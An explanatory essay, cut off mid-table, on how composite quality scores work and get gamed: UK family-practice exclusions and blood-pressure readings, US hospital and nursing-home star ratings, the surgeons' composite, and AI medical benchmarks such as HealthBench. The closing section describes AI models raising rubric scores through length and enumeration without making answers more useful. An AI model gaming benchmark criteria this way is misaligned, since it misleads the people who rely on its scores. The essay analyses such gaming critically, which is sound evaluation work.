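Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis in early 2003 and early 2005, before and after the hospital adopted the four-hour target. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54 to 66 percent. But the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 76 to 59 percent, which means that many more patients had received antibiotics for an illness they probably did not have. Welker and colleagues (2008) also found that diagnoses became less accurate after the target changed from eight hours to four, and that the time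 to the first dose did not fall meaningfully.

Friedberg and colleagues (2009) found more reassuring results in national data on emergency visits for respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. Pneumonia diagnoses and antibiotic use did not increase after public reporting began. The two results are compatible, because a few hospitals may have pushed hard to meet the target while most changed little. The national data also stopped soon after reporting began. Medicare extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure.

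### Criteria that nearly everyone meets

CMS calls a measure topped out when good and very good hospitals have almost identical scores and there is little variation overall. Some of Premier's measures were nearly topped out from the start. In the first quarter, hospitals checked the oxygen level of 97.7 percent of pneumonia patients, and three years later they checked 99.8 percent. Medicare soon retired that measure from its national reporting program. In 2011 it also decided to retire the three smoking advice measures and suspend several heart attack measures, including aspirin on arrival.

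A topped-out criterion adds nearly the same number of points to every hospital's score and can hide changes in the other criteria, as Spain and Bernard (2011) note in *Evaluation of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration*. Near the ceiling, trivial differences can also determine which hospitals earn a bonus. In hip and knee replacement, the lowest score for a top-fifth bonus rose from 97.13 in the second year to 98.81 in the fourth, and the gap between that cut-off and the next lower one shrank from 1.10 points to 0.34. In CMS's sample calculation for this area, missing two antibiotic steps out of 312 opportunities would lower a hospital's score by 0.32 points.

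Part of the convergence came from hospitals leaving. Thirty-five percent of hospitals in the bottom fifth for heart attack care in the first year had no score by the fourth, compared with 8 percent of those in the top fifth. Spain and Bernard conclude that poor performers were more likely to drop out, although some of the missing hospitals had too few patients or failed a data check.

The same ceiling appears in a comparison of hospitals that joined the Premier program with hospitals that first faced pay for performance when Medicare made it national. The early group started with a process score of 92 and the late group with 90. A decade later both had reached 98, with no noticeable difference in deaths, according to Eurasia Review's *Impact Of US Pay For Performance Programs ‘Limited And Disappointing’*.

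### Which effects came from the scoring rule

Opportunity scoring gave equal credit for every criterion, regardless of difficulty or importance. Shwartz and colleagues observe that such weights encourage providers to fix whatever is easiest. Hospitals also kept earning payment for topped-out criteria, which have no effect on an all-or-none score once every patient's care meets them.

One study of surgery supports the idea that measuring complete care provides information that scores on separate steps do not. CMS cites Stulberg and colleagues (2010), who analyzed Premier data and found that patients whose care met a full set of infection-prevention criteria were less likely to get an infection after surgery. Scores on the individual criteria were not significantly associated with infection. The steps may work best together, or hospitals that complete all of them may be more careful in other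 ways.

Other problems would have arisen under any rule for combining the measures. All-or-none scoring would still have given hospitals credit for ticking a box without giving useful advice, and it would have penalized a late antibiotic more heavily. Different weights would not have counted the patients who received antibiotics for pneumonia they did not have. Counting them would require a criterion for unnecessary treatment, or a denominator that includes everyone who might have pneumonia.

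The competition for bonuses was also separate from the scoring rule. A hospital could improve greatly and earn nothing because others remained ahead. Eight percent of the hospitals in the bottom fifth for heart failure in the first year had reached the top fifth by the fourth year. Opportunity scoring recorded the progress of the rest, but that progress did not count toward payment in the first three years.

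### The case for opportunity scoring

CMS chose opportunity scoring for practical reasons. Hospitals treat different mixes of patients, and many small ones rarely perform angioplasty, so under a measure average their scores can depend on one or two cases. In another of CMS's examples, a hospital meets 44 of 50 opportunities. Only two of the 50 are for giving a clot-dissolving drug on time, and the hospital meets one of them. Meeting the other would have raised its opportunity score by 2 points, from 88 to 90, and its measure average by more than 8 points, from 85 to 93.

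Pooling the opportunities also reduces chance variation. If misses are independent, the standard error of that hospital's score on all 50 opportunities is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for aspirin on arrival alone, which applied to 17 patients. In practice the gain is smaller, because one patient supplies several opportunities and misses tend to cluster. CMS can also score a hospital when none of its patients is eligible for a given criterion, without guessing the missing result.

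Partial credit matters most to hospitals that start far behind. Assuming independence, a heart failure patient eligible for all four criteria would have had a 17 percent chance of getting all four at the program's average starting rates. A hospital that gave discharge instructions to another 10 percent of such patients would gain 2.5 points under opportunity scoring, but all-or-none scoring would credit it only for patients who also received the other three. Opportunity scoring rewards early progress more dependably, provided that each criterion benefits patients by itself and the easy ones do not crowd out the important ones.

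## Weighted points and star ratings in use

Opportunity scoring gives equal credit for every criterion met. A payer that thinks one criterion matters more can give it a larger weight, but then someone has to choose the weights. Programs that score family doctors in the UK, American hospitals and nursing homes, and heart surgeons have used weighted composites for years, and they chose the weights in very different ways.

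### Points for family doctors

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service (NHS) began paying family practices under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) describes the scheme's first two years. A practice could earn up to 1,050 points on 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical. In the second year a point was worth about £125 to an average practice, so full marks brought in about £130,000 for a practice of four doctors. The table gives four of the indicators for coronary heart disease.

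| Indicator | Maximum points | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Practice keeps a register of these patients | 6 | none (yes or no) |
| Blood pressure recorded in the past 15 months | 7 | 90% |
| Latest blood pressure 150/90 or lower | 19 | 70% |
| Patients with a recent heart attack take an ACE inhibitor | 7 | 70% |

Most clinical indicators are percentages, calculated as N ÷ (P − E), where P is the number of patients on the practice's register for the disease, E is the number the practice excluded as unsuitable for the indicator, and N is the number who met the target. A practice earned no points until it reached a lower threshold of 25 percent. From there the points rose in a straight line to the maximum at the upper threshold, and further improvement earned no more points.

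Suppose a practice has 100 patients with coronary heart disease and controls the blood pressure of 60 of them. It earns 19 × (60 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or 14.8 points. If it controls ten more patients' blood pressure, it reaches 70 percent and earns all 19. It can also earn all 19 by excluding 15 of the 40 patients whose blood pressure is too high, because 60 out of 85 is just over 70 percent.

If a practice succeeds with N of the D patients who count toward the indicator, one more success among them raises its percentage by 1/D. Excluding one failure raises it by N ÷ (D(D − 1)), which is close to the current success rate divided by D. Below the upper threshold, an exclusion is therefore worth about 60 percent as much as a real success to a practice that succeeds with 60 percent of its patients, and about 80 percent as much to one that succeeds with 80 percent.

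A practice could also change P by leaving a difficult patient off the register. The incentive to do so depended on whether the practice was above the upper threshold, because the value of a point rose with the square root of the number of registered patients. A practice below the threshold lost money by registering another patient who missed the target, while one above it gained money by registering any patient.

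### Who gets excluded

Doctors could exclude a patient on nine grounds. Some were clinical, such as a terminal illness, and one covered patients who ignored three invitations within a year. These exclusions protected patients, because without them a doctor would have lost money by not prescribing blood pressure drugs to someone dying of cancer.

Healthcare Economist's *Pay for performance programs in the United Kingdom* (2009) quotes a study by Doran, Fullwood and colleagues of English practices in the first year. The median practice excluded 6 percent of patients. Practices with higher exclusion rates tended to report higher achievement, and the exclusion rate predicted achievement better than any other factor the study examined. A few practices appeared to have scored high by excluding large numbers of patients. About 1 percent of practices excluded more than 15 percent of their patients.

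Doran and colleagues' 2008 study of the second year was more reassuring. They found a median exclusion rate of 5.3 percent and little evidence of widespread gaming. The pattern across indicators also seems to reflect clinical judgment more than attempts to raise scores. By 2008/09 the median exclusion rate was under 3 percent for indicators that only required a measurement and 10 percent for those that required a treatment, with a peak of 24 percent for beta-blockers, which many patients can't tolerate. But treatment targets are also harder to meet, so a practice that wanted to hide failures would exclude patients from the same indicators.

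A low average exclusion rate doesn't show whether the exclusions were honest, so Gravelle and colleagues compared Scottish practices that had a financial motive to exclude patients with those that didn't. A practice that had already passed the upper threshold in the first year gained nothing by excluding more patients. One that had fallen short did gain, and the price of a point rose by about 75 percent in the second year. The comparison covered 916 practices and allowed for patients' age, health, poverty and ethnicity. Practices that had fallen short excluded 8.55 percent of patients in the second year, compared with an estimated 7.25 percent if they had had no reason to game the system. Another estimate in the same paper puts the excess at 0.87 percent of patients, or about one exclusion in nine. Practices that had passed the threshold also reported about 3.5 percent more patients with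 each disease than they would have if they had fallen short, as expected from the payment formula.

Practices that miss a target may have sicker patients in ways that census data do not capture, and sicker patients justify more exclusions. Comparing indicators within each practice removes some of this problem, and the 2010 version of the study, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, found signs of gaming within practices as well as between them. The effect is real but modest, and about 91 percent of practices exceeded the upper thresholds. They could have treated 11.8 percent fewer patients without losing income.

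*Exclusion of patients from quality measurement of diabetes care* found that excluded patients in 23 London practices were less likely to reach treatment targets. A 2025 review of reviews, *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, adds that older patients, poorer patients and those with several illnesses were slightly more likely to be excluded, and that excluded patients were more likely to die within the following year. Proper use of the rule would produce the same pattern, since doctors are supposed to exclude dying patients. Even so, a practice's published score best describes its healthier patients.

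Exclusions also reduce the share of patients a practice must treat to reach a threshold. In 2005, practices excluded 25 percent of heart disease patients from the beta-blocker indicator and needed to treat only half of the rest, or 38 percent of all the patients, for full payment. *Mind the gap* (2008) argues that once a doctor has removed the unsuitable patients, the upper threshold should be 100 percent. That seems right where every remaining patient would benefit. But some patients can't lower their blood pressure without side effects that don't qualify them for exclusion, so a 100 percent target for blood pressure would put pressure on doctors to overtreat or to exclude more freely.

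### Blood pressures at the target

A blood pressure cut-off such as 150/90 can affect the readings themselves, because the person who takes the reading also gets paid for it. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, cite evidence that readings which counted toward payment were lower than those taken at other times of year, and clustered at the target.

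The NHS temporarily set a stricter blood pressure target in the scheme for younger patients with hypertension, and economists followed the records of 107,148 people through the change. Doctors prescribed blood pressure drugs to another 1.2 percent of patients, as intended. They also became 8.8 percentage points more likely to take another reading when a patient's first missed the stricter target. Exclusions rose by 0.8 points. The share of patients with a recorded pressure exactly at the new target rose by 3.1 points, to 16.6 percent.

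Taking a second reading is good practice, since many people's blood pressure rises when they see a doctor. The problem is stopping at the first reading that passes. Suppose a patient's true average is 145, the target is 140 and readings vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10. One reading meets the target 31 percent of the time. If the doctor repeats the test after each failure, the patient passes within two readings 52 percent of the time and within three 67 percent of the time. The recorded rate of control has doubled, even though nobody has written down a false number. The cluster of patients exactly at the target is harder to explain innocently, and the most likely cause is rounding down.

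### What the money changed

Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of QOF and compared each indicator with its earlier trend. The table gives the median change in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | One year after payment began | Three years after it began | Three years after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex process, such as examining the feet of people with diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
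| Intermediate outcome, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatment or vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |

Care was already improving before 2004, and the three-year figures assume that it would have kept improving at the same pace without the payments. That is unlikely for indicators already near 100 percent, so the lasting benefit may be larger than it looks. The last column mostly covers different indicators from the others, which exaggerates the contrast. For 14 sets of indicators with data on both the start and end of payment, the median gain after three years of payment was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after payment ended was 3.9 points.

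The losses are better evidence than the gains because recorded quality was steady before the payments stopped. Scotland abolished QOF in April 2016 while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators. Three years later, Scotland had fallen behind on ten of them. The gap was 40 percentage points for recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness, 23 for diabetic foot screening and 14 for controlled blood pressure in people with hypertension. There was no significant gap in flu vaccination.

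Some of that decline was in record-keeping. Doctors recorded care plans and foot checks by ticking a box, and QOF treated a missing blood pressure reading as a failure, so a practice that measured fewer people would appear to control fewer people's blood pressure. Blood sugar results, which come from a laboratory, fell much less. The gap was 5 points for the loosest blood sugar target, and Scotland's results on the strictest one hardly changed in the first year. But a doctor who doesn't measure a patient's blood pressure can't treat it either, so some of the decline was in care too.

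Smaller changes produced the same kind of response. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that checks on weight, cholesterol and alcohol use in people with serious mental illness changed at once when the NHS dropped the indicators, and again when it brought them back. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 practices accepted an offer to leave QOF without losing money and join a local scheme meant to promote more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, report only a small decline in performance there. The local scheme may have protected those practices from the declines seen in Scotland.

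QOF's benefit to patients' health is uncertain. Emergency hospital admissions for the conditions it covered fell relative to other admissions, though other programs also aimed to reduce these admissions. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries.

### Work that earned no points

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that doctors paid for some tasks will neglect the rest. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, a 2011 paper by Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, tested this with the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. It followed 23 activities that QOF rewarded and 19 that QOF did not. In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose above their earlier trends, while the unrewarded ones as a group stayed on theirs. By the third year, the unrewarded group had fallen below its trend.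 Unrewarded measurements, such as thyroid tests for older women with depression, were 5.6 percent below theirs.

The unrewarded activities still improved over the period, but more slowly. Every practice in the country joined QOF at the same time, so the researchers had no comparison group and had to assume that the old trends would have continued without it. Patients also reported seeing the same doctor slightly less often, and many staff told interviewers that the indicators drew attention away from patients' own concerns.

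*Multitasking two part contracts and bunching an application to doctors tasks* (2025), however, used kinks in the payment formula to estimate how UK family doctors' tasks in managing chronic diseases affect one another, and found that some tasks made others easier and no pair competed. This fits the studies in which rewarding an activity for one group of patients increased it for other groups too. Both findings can be true. A doctor who calls in a patient with diabetes for a blood pressure check can easily test cholesterol in the same visit, while a patient with depression, whom no payment brings in, waits longer. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a payer can safely use stronger incentives within a cluster of related tasks than across a doctor's whole job.

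### What the points were worth in health

The government and doctors' representatives negotiated QOF's weights. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, checked those weights against published estimates of how many lives each indicator could save. They found estimates of lives saved or healthy years gained for 28 indicators, which carried 41 percent of the money.

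In 2004, a practice could earn up to £1,425 for controlling blood pressure in people with coronary heart disease and up to £225 for vaccinating people with diabetes against flu. Yet the vaccinations were estimated to save about six times as many lives. For each expected life saved, a one-percentage-point improvement in blood pressure control earned a practice over 40 times as much as the same improvement in vaccination.

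Across 22 indicators, the correlation between payment and lives saved was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. For healthy years gained, the correlation was 0.43, but this analysis covered only nine indicators and could have missed a moderate relationship. A payer may also have reason to pay more for harder work, and a vaccination takes a nurse a few minutes. The estimate for flu vaccine did not come from randomized trials and may be too high. None of this explains a fortyfold difference very well. The weights look like payment for effort, which doctors could reasonably negotiate for, but a patient would read a practice's total score as a measure of good care.

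QOF has shrunk. According to the King's Fund, a health policy charity, one recent contract moved £100 million out of it and left more than £500 million in.

### How one measure took over a hospital's safety score

CMS began publishing an overall star rating for hospitals in 2016, based on measures sorted into seven groups. Deaths, safety, readmissions and patient experience each had a weight of 22 percent, and three groups of process measures had 4 percent each. CMS chose these weights as a matter of policy but used a statistical method called a latent variable model to set the weights within each group.

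Such a model assumes that the measures in a group are reflective, meaning that they are all signs of one trait (here a hospital's safety), and estimates how strongly each measure correlates with that trait. If λ is a measure's correlation with the trait, the measure's weight in the best estimate of the trait is proportional to λ ÷ (1 − λ²). When the measures barely correlate with each other, the model may fit the data best by treating a single measure as the trait itself. In a group of eight measures, one with a λ of 0.9 and seven with a λ of 0.2, the first measure gets 76 percent of the total weight.

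Something similar happened in the safety group, which had six infection measures, one measure of complications after hip and knee replacement, and PSI-90. In the early ratings, PSI-90 had by far the largest weight, so a hospital could reduce most of its infections with almost no change in its safety score. When CMS ran the model on newer data in 2018, most of the weight shifted to the hip and knee measure. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago protested when it learned that it was about to fall from five stars to three, and CMS postponed the release.

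PSI-90 was a poor measure to depend on. It is itself a composite, built from billing records, and Shwartz and colleagues list the objections to it as of 2015. One of its parts counted blood clots after surgery, and a hospital that scans more patients finds more clots, so careful hospitals could look unsafe. Another counted accidental cuts during operations, many of which did the patient no harm. AHRQ later revised the composite so that its weights reflect harm as well as frequency, but a hospital can still lower its reported clot rate by scanning fewer patients.

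In 2021 CMS dropped the model. Each group's score is now a simple average of its measures, and the three process groups have been combined into one with a weight of 12 percent. If a hospital reports all eight safety measures, PSI-90 makes up one eighth of 22 percent, or 2.75 percent of the total. Hospitals can calculate this themselves, and the weights no longer change with the data. The drawback is that a measure based on a handful of infections counts as much as one based on thousands of patients. If a small hospital reports only three safety measures, each makes up 7.3 percent of its rating.

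### A gate on the fifth star

A weighted sum lets a hospital compensate for poor safety. The group scores are in standard deviations, so a hospital one standard deviation below average on safety loses 0.22 points. It can make this up by scoring 0.28 standard deviations above average in every other group, and if it scores even higher in those groups, it can earn five stars.

CMS changed this in its outpatient payment rule for calendar year 2026. The change applies to hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety that report at least three safety measures. These hospitals can receive at most four stars in the 2026 ratings. From 2027, they instead lose one star, with a minimum rating of one star.

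| Stars from the weighted sum | 2026 rating with poor safety | Rating from 2027 with poor safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

This adds a gate to a weighted sum. The 2026 version affects only hospitals that would otherwise have five stars, and few of those have such a poor safety score. It protects the meaning of the top rating but gives other hospitals no new reason to improve. The 2027 version applies to every hospital with two stars or more.

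Both versions make the cutoff far more important than any other point on the safety scale. A hospital just below it can gain a star through a slight improvement, while one far below gets no such benefit until it reaches the cutoff. The cutoff is also relative, so a quarter of the hospitals will fall below it even if all of them become safer. Both versions depend on how well the underlying measures capture safety. If a hospital falls below the cutoff because thorough scanning finds more clots, it loses more for good care than it did under the weighted sum. An absolute standard, applied to events that hospitals can't easily overlook, would avoid much of this.

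The stars do not directly set a hospital's payments, so hospitals have less to gain from gaming them. There is little direct evidence that hospitals manipulate the overall rating, although several of its measures are also used in programs that do affect payment. The rating's instability is better documented. A small change in method can move a hospital into a different star category.

### Nursing homes that reported on themselves

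CMS has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008, partly using data that the homes supply themselves. The ratings are based on inspections by state officials, staffing levels, and quality measures such as the share of residents with serious falls or bedsores. For the first decade, nursing homes reported their own staffing, and they still assess their own residents for many of the quality measures.

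The overall rating starts from the inspection result and adds or subtracts stars in steps, instead of taking a weighted average of the parts. Under the original rules, a home gained a star if its staffing rating was four or five stars and higher than its inspection rating, and lost one if its staffing rating was one star. It then gained a star for five-star quality measures or lost one for one-star measures. A home with a three-star inspection could thus reach five stars overall through self-reported data. A home with a one-star inspection could gain no more than one star from the other two parts, which limited how much self-reported data could raise the ratings of the worst homes.

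Self-reported scores rose quickly. Inspection scores could not rise in the same way because inspectors grade homes largely against others in the same state. In early 2015 CMS raised the standards for the quality measures and added measures of antipsychotic drug use. About two thirds of homes immediately lost stars on quality measures, and about a third lost stars overall. In 2018 CMS replaced the staffing forms, which had covered about two weeks around an inspection, with daily payroll records. The records showed that most homes had lower staffing than they had claimed, and that staffing dropped sharply at weekends. Some homes may have brought in extra staff for the inspection, which would explain part of the difference, so a form could be accurate for its two weeks and still mislead families about usual staffing.

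Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) also checked the quality measures against hospital bills. They identified about 150,000 falls between 2011 and 2015 that put nursing home residents in the hospital with a major injury. The homes had reported only 57.5 percent of them. Poor record-keeping could account for some of the gap, but a home that left falls unreported for any reason received a better rating than an equally dangerous home that reported them.

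Exclusions played a part here, as they did in Britain. The measure of antipsychotic use leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are an accepted treatment. After CMS began publishing the measure, diagnoses of schizophrenia in nursing homes rose sharply, although the illness usually begins in early adulthood. In 2023 CMS started auditing these diagnoses. A home that fails the audit drops to one star on its quality measures for six months. This penalty makes honest reporting a gate, which seems better than using a cut-off on the reported numbers as the gate, because a dishonest home can change those numbers.

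### The surgeons' composite

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons built a composite that avoids several of these faults. It rates coronary bypass surgery on 11 measures in four domains, and a patient either passes or fails each domain. A patient passes the first domain by surviving and the second by avoiding all five major complications, which include stroke and kidney failure. The third requires that the surgeon use an artery from the chest wall for the bypass, because it stays open longer than a vein, and the fourth requires that the patient receive all four recommended drugs. The complication and drug domains are therefore all-or-none, while the overall score is a weighted combination of the four domains.

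The society's statisticians weighted the domains by dividing each domain's score by its standard deviation across hospitals, so that a typical difference between hospitals counts the same in every domain. Death rates vary by only about one percentage point, while drug prescribing varies by many, so each point of mortality gets a much larger weight. The table shows how large a change in each domain has the same effect on the composite.

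| Domain | Equivalent change |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 percentage point |
| Major complications | 8 percentage points |
| Use of the chest-wall artery | 11 percentage points |
| All four drugs | 28 percentage points |

A panel of surgeons then judged these trade-offs reasonable. This step is easy to skip but probably matters most, because a standard deviation doesn't measure how much a death should count. If hospitals had happened to differ more in their death rates than in their prescribing, the weights would have been indefensible.

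The structure also limits the harshness of all-or-none scoring. A hospital that forgets one of the four drugs for an extra 10 percent of its patients loses all drug credit for those patients, but this lowers its score only as much as a rise in mortality of about a third of a percentage point. To make up for extra deaths, a hospital would have to improve its prescribing by an implausible amount.

The society gives hospitals one to three stars. A hospital gets one star only if there is about a 99 percent probability that it is worse than average, and three only if there is the same probability that it is better, so most hospitals get two. A family learns less from three categories than from five, but a hospital seldom gains or loses a star by chance.

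Hospitals supply their own data here too. The society audits a sample of them each year, and surgeons have a professional interest in the database, which they also use for research. Risk adjustment is the weak point, because a hospital that records more illnesses in its patients has a higher expected death rate and so looks better. New York State published death rates for bypass surgery in the early 1990s, and Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease more than doubled within about two years. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase. Surgeons can also turn away patients whose risk the model underestimates, and changing the domain weights would not reveal this.

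### Choosing weights, or publishing none

Equal weights, expert weights and weights from data have each failed in at least one of these programs. CMS's model based weights on correlation, which need not reflect importance. Negotiators set QOF's weights, and health gain had little visible influence on them. Equal weights are the easiest to explain, and they improved the hospital stars, but they make a topic's weight depend on how many measures it has. If CMS adds two more infection measures to the safety group, each of the others loses a fifth of its weight, even though no one decided that it matters less.

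The National Quality Forum, a US organization that endorses quality measures, asked developers in its *Composite Performance Measure Evaluation Guidance* (2013) to state their idea of quality, give a reason for each component, and justify the weights with an analysis. Developers had submitted 31 composites since 2007, and 25 were endorsed at the time. Many submissions had included little more than a list of the components, often with no analysis of how much each one contributed to the score. A reviewer who had asked for that analysis would have spotted the dominance of PSI-90 immediately.

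The guidance also discusses balancing measures, which track harm that another measure might cause. For example, if a hospital gets credit when its catheterization team opens a blocked artery within 90 minutes, a balancing measure could count how often the hospital calls in the team too early or without good reason. The expert panel had trouble deciding whether such measures belong inside a composite, where a hospital's speed could offset its false alarms, or should be reported separately so that the false alarms stay visible.

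Some critics oppose publishing any composite. In 2015 the Health Foundation, a British charity, reviewed indicators for family practices at the health secretary's request and advised against a single score, partly because it would hide differences between the kinds of care within a practice. Later evidence from Allanson and Cookson (2022) supports that concern. *Comparing healthcare quality* found only weak correlations across English areas between total QOF scores, official inspection ratings and patients' accounts of their care. An area whose practices earn nearly all their points may still have unhappy patients, and a single score combining all three measures would describe none of them well.

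The objection is strongest where the parts measure unrelated things and readers want different things from them, as with a whole hospital or a family practice. A person choosing where to have a hip replaced has little use for a rating that mixes heart failure deaths with emergency room waiting times. The objection is weaker for bypass surgery, where every patient faces the same operation and nearly all would agree that survival matters most. Withholding the total doesn't remove the need to choose. Allanson and Cookson cite research in which patients were more likely to pick practices with higher QOF totals and would travel somewhat farther to reach them. Without an official total, such patients would have to weigh dozens of percentages themselves or rely on a newspaper's ranking, with weights that nobody had to justify.

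## How rubrics score AI answers, and how well the scores hold up

HealthBench is a weighted composite, like the scheme that paid British family doctors, except that every conversation has its own list of criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The model being graded writes the next reply in each conversation, and a judge checks the reply against that conversation's criteria.

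### From points to a score

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the benchmark, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
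| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about doses | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points, here 22. An answer meets a negative criterion when it commits the fault described. An answer that meets all four positive criteria scores 1 if it commits no fault, and 14 ÷ 22, or 0.64, if its only fault is inventing clinical information. An answer that invents clinical information and meets only the positive criterion about doses scores −4 ÷ 22, or −0.18.

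HealthBench keeps negative scores like this one and clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. The usual training formula clips each answer's score. If one answer scores 1 and another −0.18, HealthBench's average is 0.41, but clipping each score first would make it 0.50. On HealthBench, a dangerous answer can therefore offset part of a good answer's score, and a second serious fault in the same answer can lower the average further.

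Each conversation has its own divisor, so all 5,000 count equally, as patients do under a patient average. But a given number of points then changes the score less when physicians have listed more desirable things for the conversation. In the insulin example, inventing clinical information lowers the score by 36 percentage points. In a rubric with 233 positive points, like the one for the car accident, a fault worth −8 would lower it by about 3.

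About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, 16 percent attention to context, 8 percent clear communication and 4 percent following instructions. The benchmark also has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria for important behaviors on which physicians strongly agreed.

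### Credit for listing

When so many criteria reward completeness, an answer that mentions more things has more chances to score. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (allenlimd, 2026) makes this criticism of a different medical rubric, which Brodeur and colleagues used in a study in *Science*. The study's most quoted result is that an AI model scored 89 percent on a set of patient-management cases, compared with 34 percent for physicians.

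According to the critique, one question in that rubric is about how to investigate unintended weight loss. An answer can earn 19 points across 22 items and loses none for wrong or unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as screening for food insecurity. A doctor who chose the eight most useful items, at a point each, would score 42 percent. A model that listed 40 tests could get nearly full marks, even if half of them would only delay the diagnosis.

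The critique gives another example from the same study, scored on a different scale. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, the model proposed four specialist consultations and more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The plan earned one point out of two, the grade for a "helpful" answer.

allenlimd also points out that the model's lead was largest on the additive checklist. It was not significant on a measure of whether the answer included the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. That pattern fits the complaint, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and in the physicians they used for comparison. In five of the six, the physicians' results came from earlier publications, so different graders may account for part of the 55-point gap.

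The remaining experiment compared a model with two physicians on 76 real emergency patients. At triage, the model's top diagnosis was correct for 67 percent of patients, and the physicians' for 55 and 50 percent. By admission, when more information was available, the model was right for 82 percent and the physicians for 79 and 70 percent. If only the top diagnosis counted, as the critique describes, a longer list could not have produced the model's lead at triage. Listing more diagnoses may have inflated the 89 percent, but it does not explain all of the model's success. The critique also quotes a warning from Brodeur and colleagues that benchmarks may overstate how well models would perform on messier clinical data.

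HealthBench's negative criteria can penalize an answer for recommending an unnecessary test, but only if a physician anticipated that test when writing the rubric. A small deduction for every recommended test would also penalize the unnecessary ones that physicians missed, though it would discourage some useful tests.

### A charge for length

OpenAI now applies a charge of this kind to length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making the answers more useful. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and worked out how much the score rose with length. Its adjustment is

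adjusted score = raw score − c × (L − 2,000) ÷ 500,

where L is the length of the answer in characters. The charge c is 2.99 points out of 100 for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. For HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations about clinicians' own work, it is 1.47. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. At HealthBench's rate, the 10,890-character reply to "My baby has a fever" would lose 53 points.

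The very small length penalty for HealthBench Consensus suggests that an answer can cover the most important behaviors without being long. But the penalty may also be small because recent models already score about 95 percent on that version, so extra text can't raise the score much.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
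| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 52.1 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 66.7 | 60 | 74.2 | 62.1 |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is the source of both kinds of score for the model. If Anthropic used the same length penalties as OpenAI, the model's answers averaged about 3,100 characters on HealthBench and 6,100 on HealthBench Professional. Adjusting for length cuts the model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench from 14.6 points to 5. Even the smaller lead is uncertain, because Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and a different judge can change the scores considerably. Setup mistakes can change them too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports revised HealthBench scores because the original test was misconfigured.

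The adjustment also affects how much a new model seems to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score on HealthBench is 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's, but its adjusted score is 3.6 points higher. The additional 2.4 points come from its answers being about 400 characters shorter on average.

A length penalty discourages text that meets no criterion, but it does little to stop a model from gaining points by adding one sentence for each easy criterion. At HealthBench's rate, a 100-character sentence lowers the score by 0.6 points. In the insulin example, one sentence about consulting a healthcare provider adds 18 points, and even in the rubric with 233 points, stating that the pain followed the accident adds 3.4. The penalty also applies to useful detail, and OpenAI estimated it from its own models, whose extra sentences may be more or less valuable than those from another company's models.

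Length may also have affected HealthBench's comparison with physicians. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while the best models of April 2025 scored 0.49. If the physicians wrote briefly, they lost points for it, but OpenAI's linear length adjustment would add back at most 0.12, even for an empty answer. Brevity could therefore explain only part of the gap, unless the adjustment greatly underestimates how many points very short answers lose.

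### A different judge

Inspect Evals repeated parts of HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had used. The table shows scores on HealthBench Hard. The Inspect Evals scores come from 250 conversations and have standard errors of about 0.02.

| Model | Original score | Score in the repeat |
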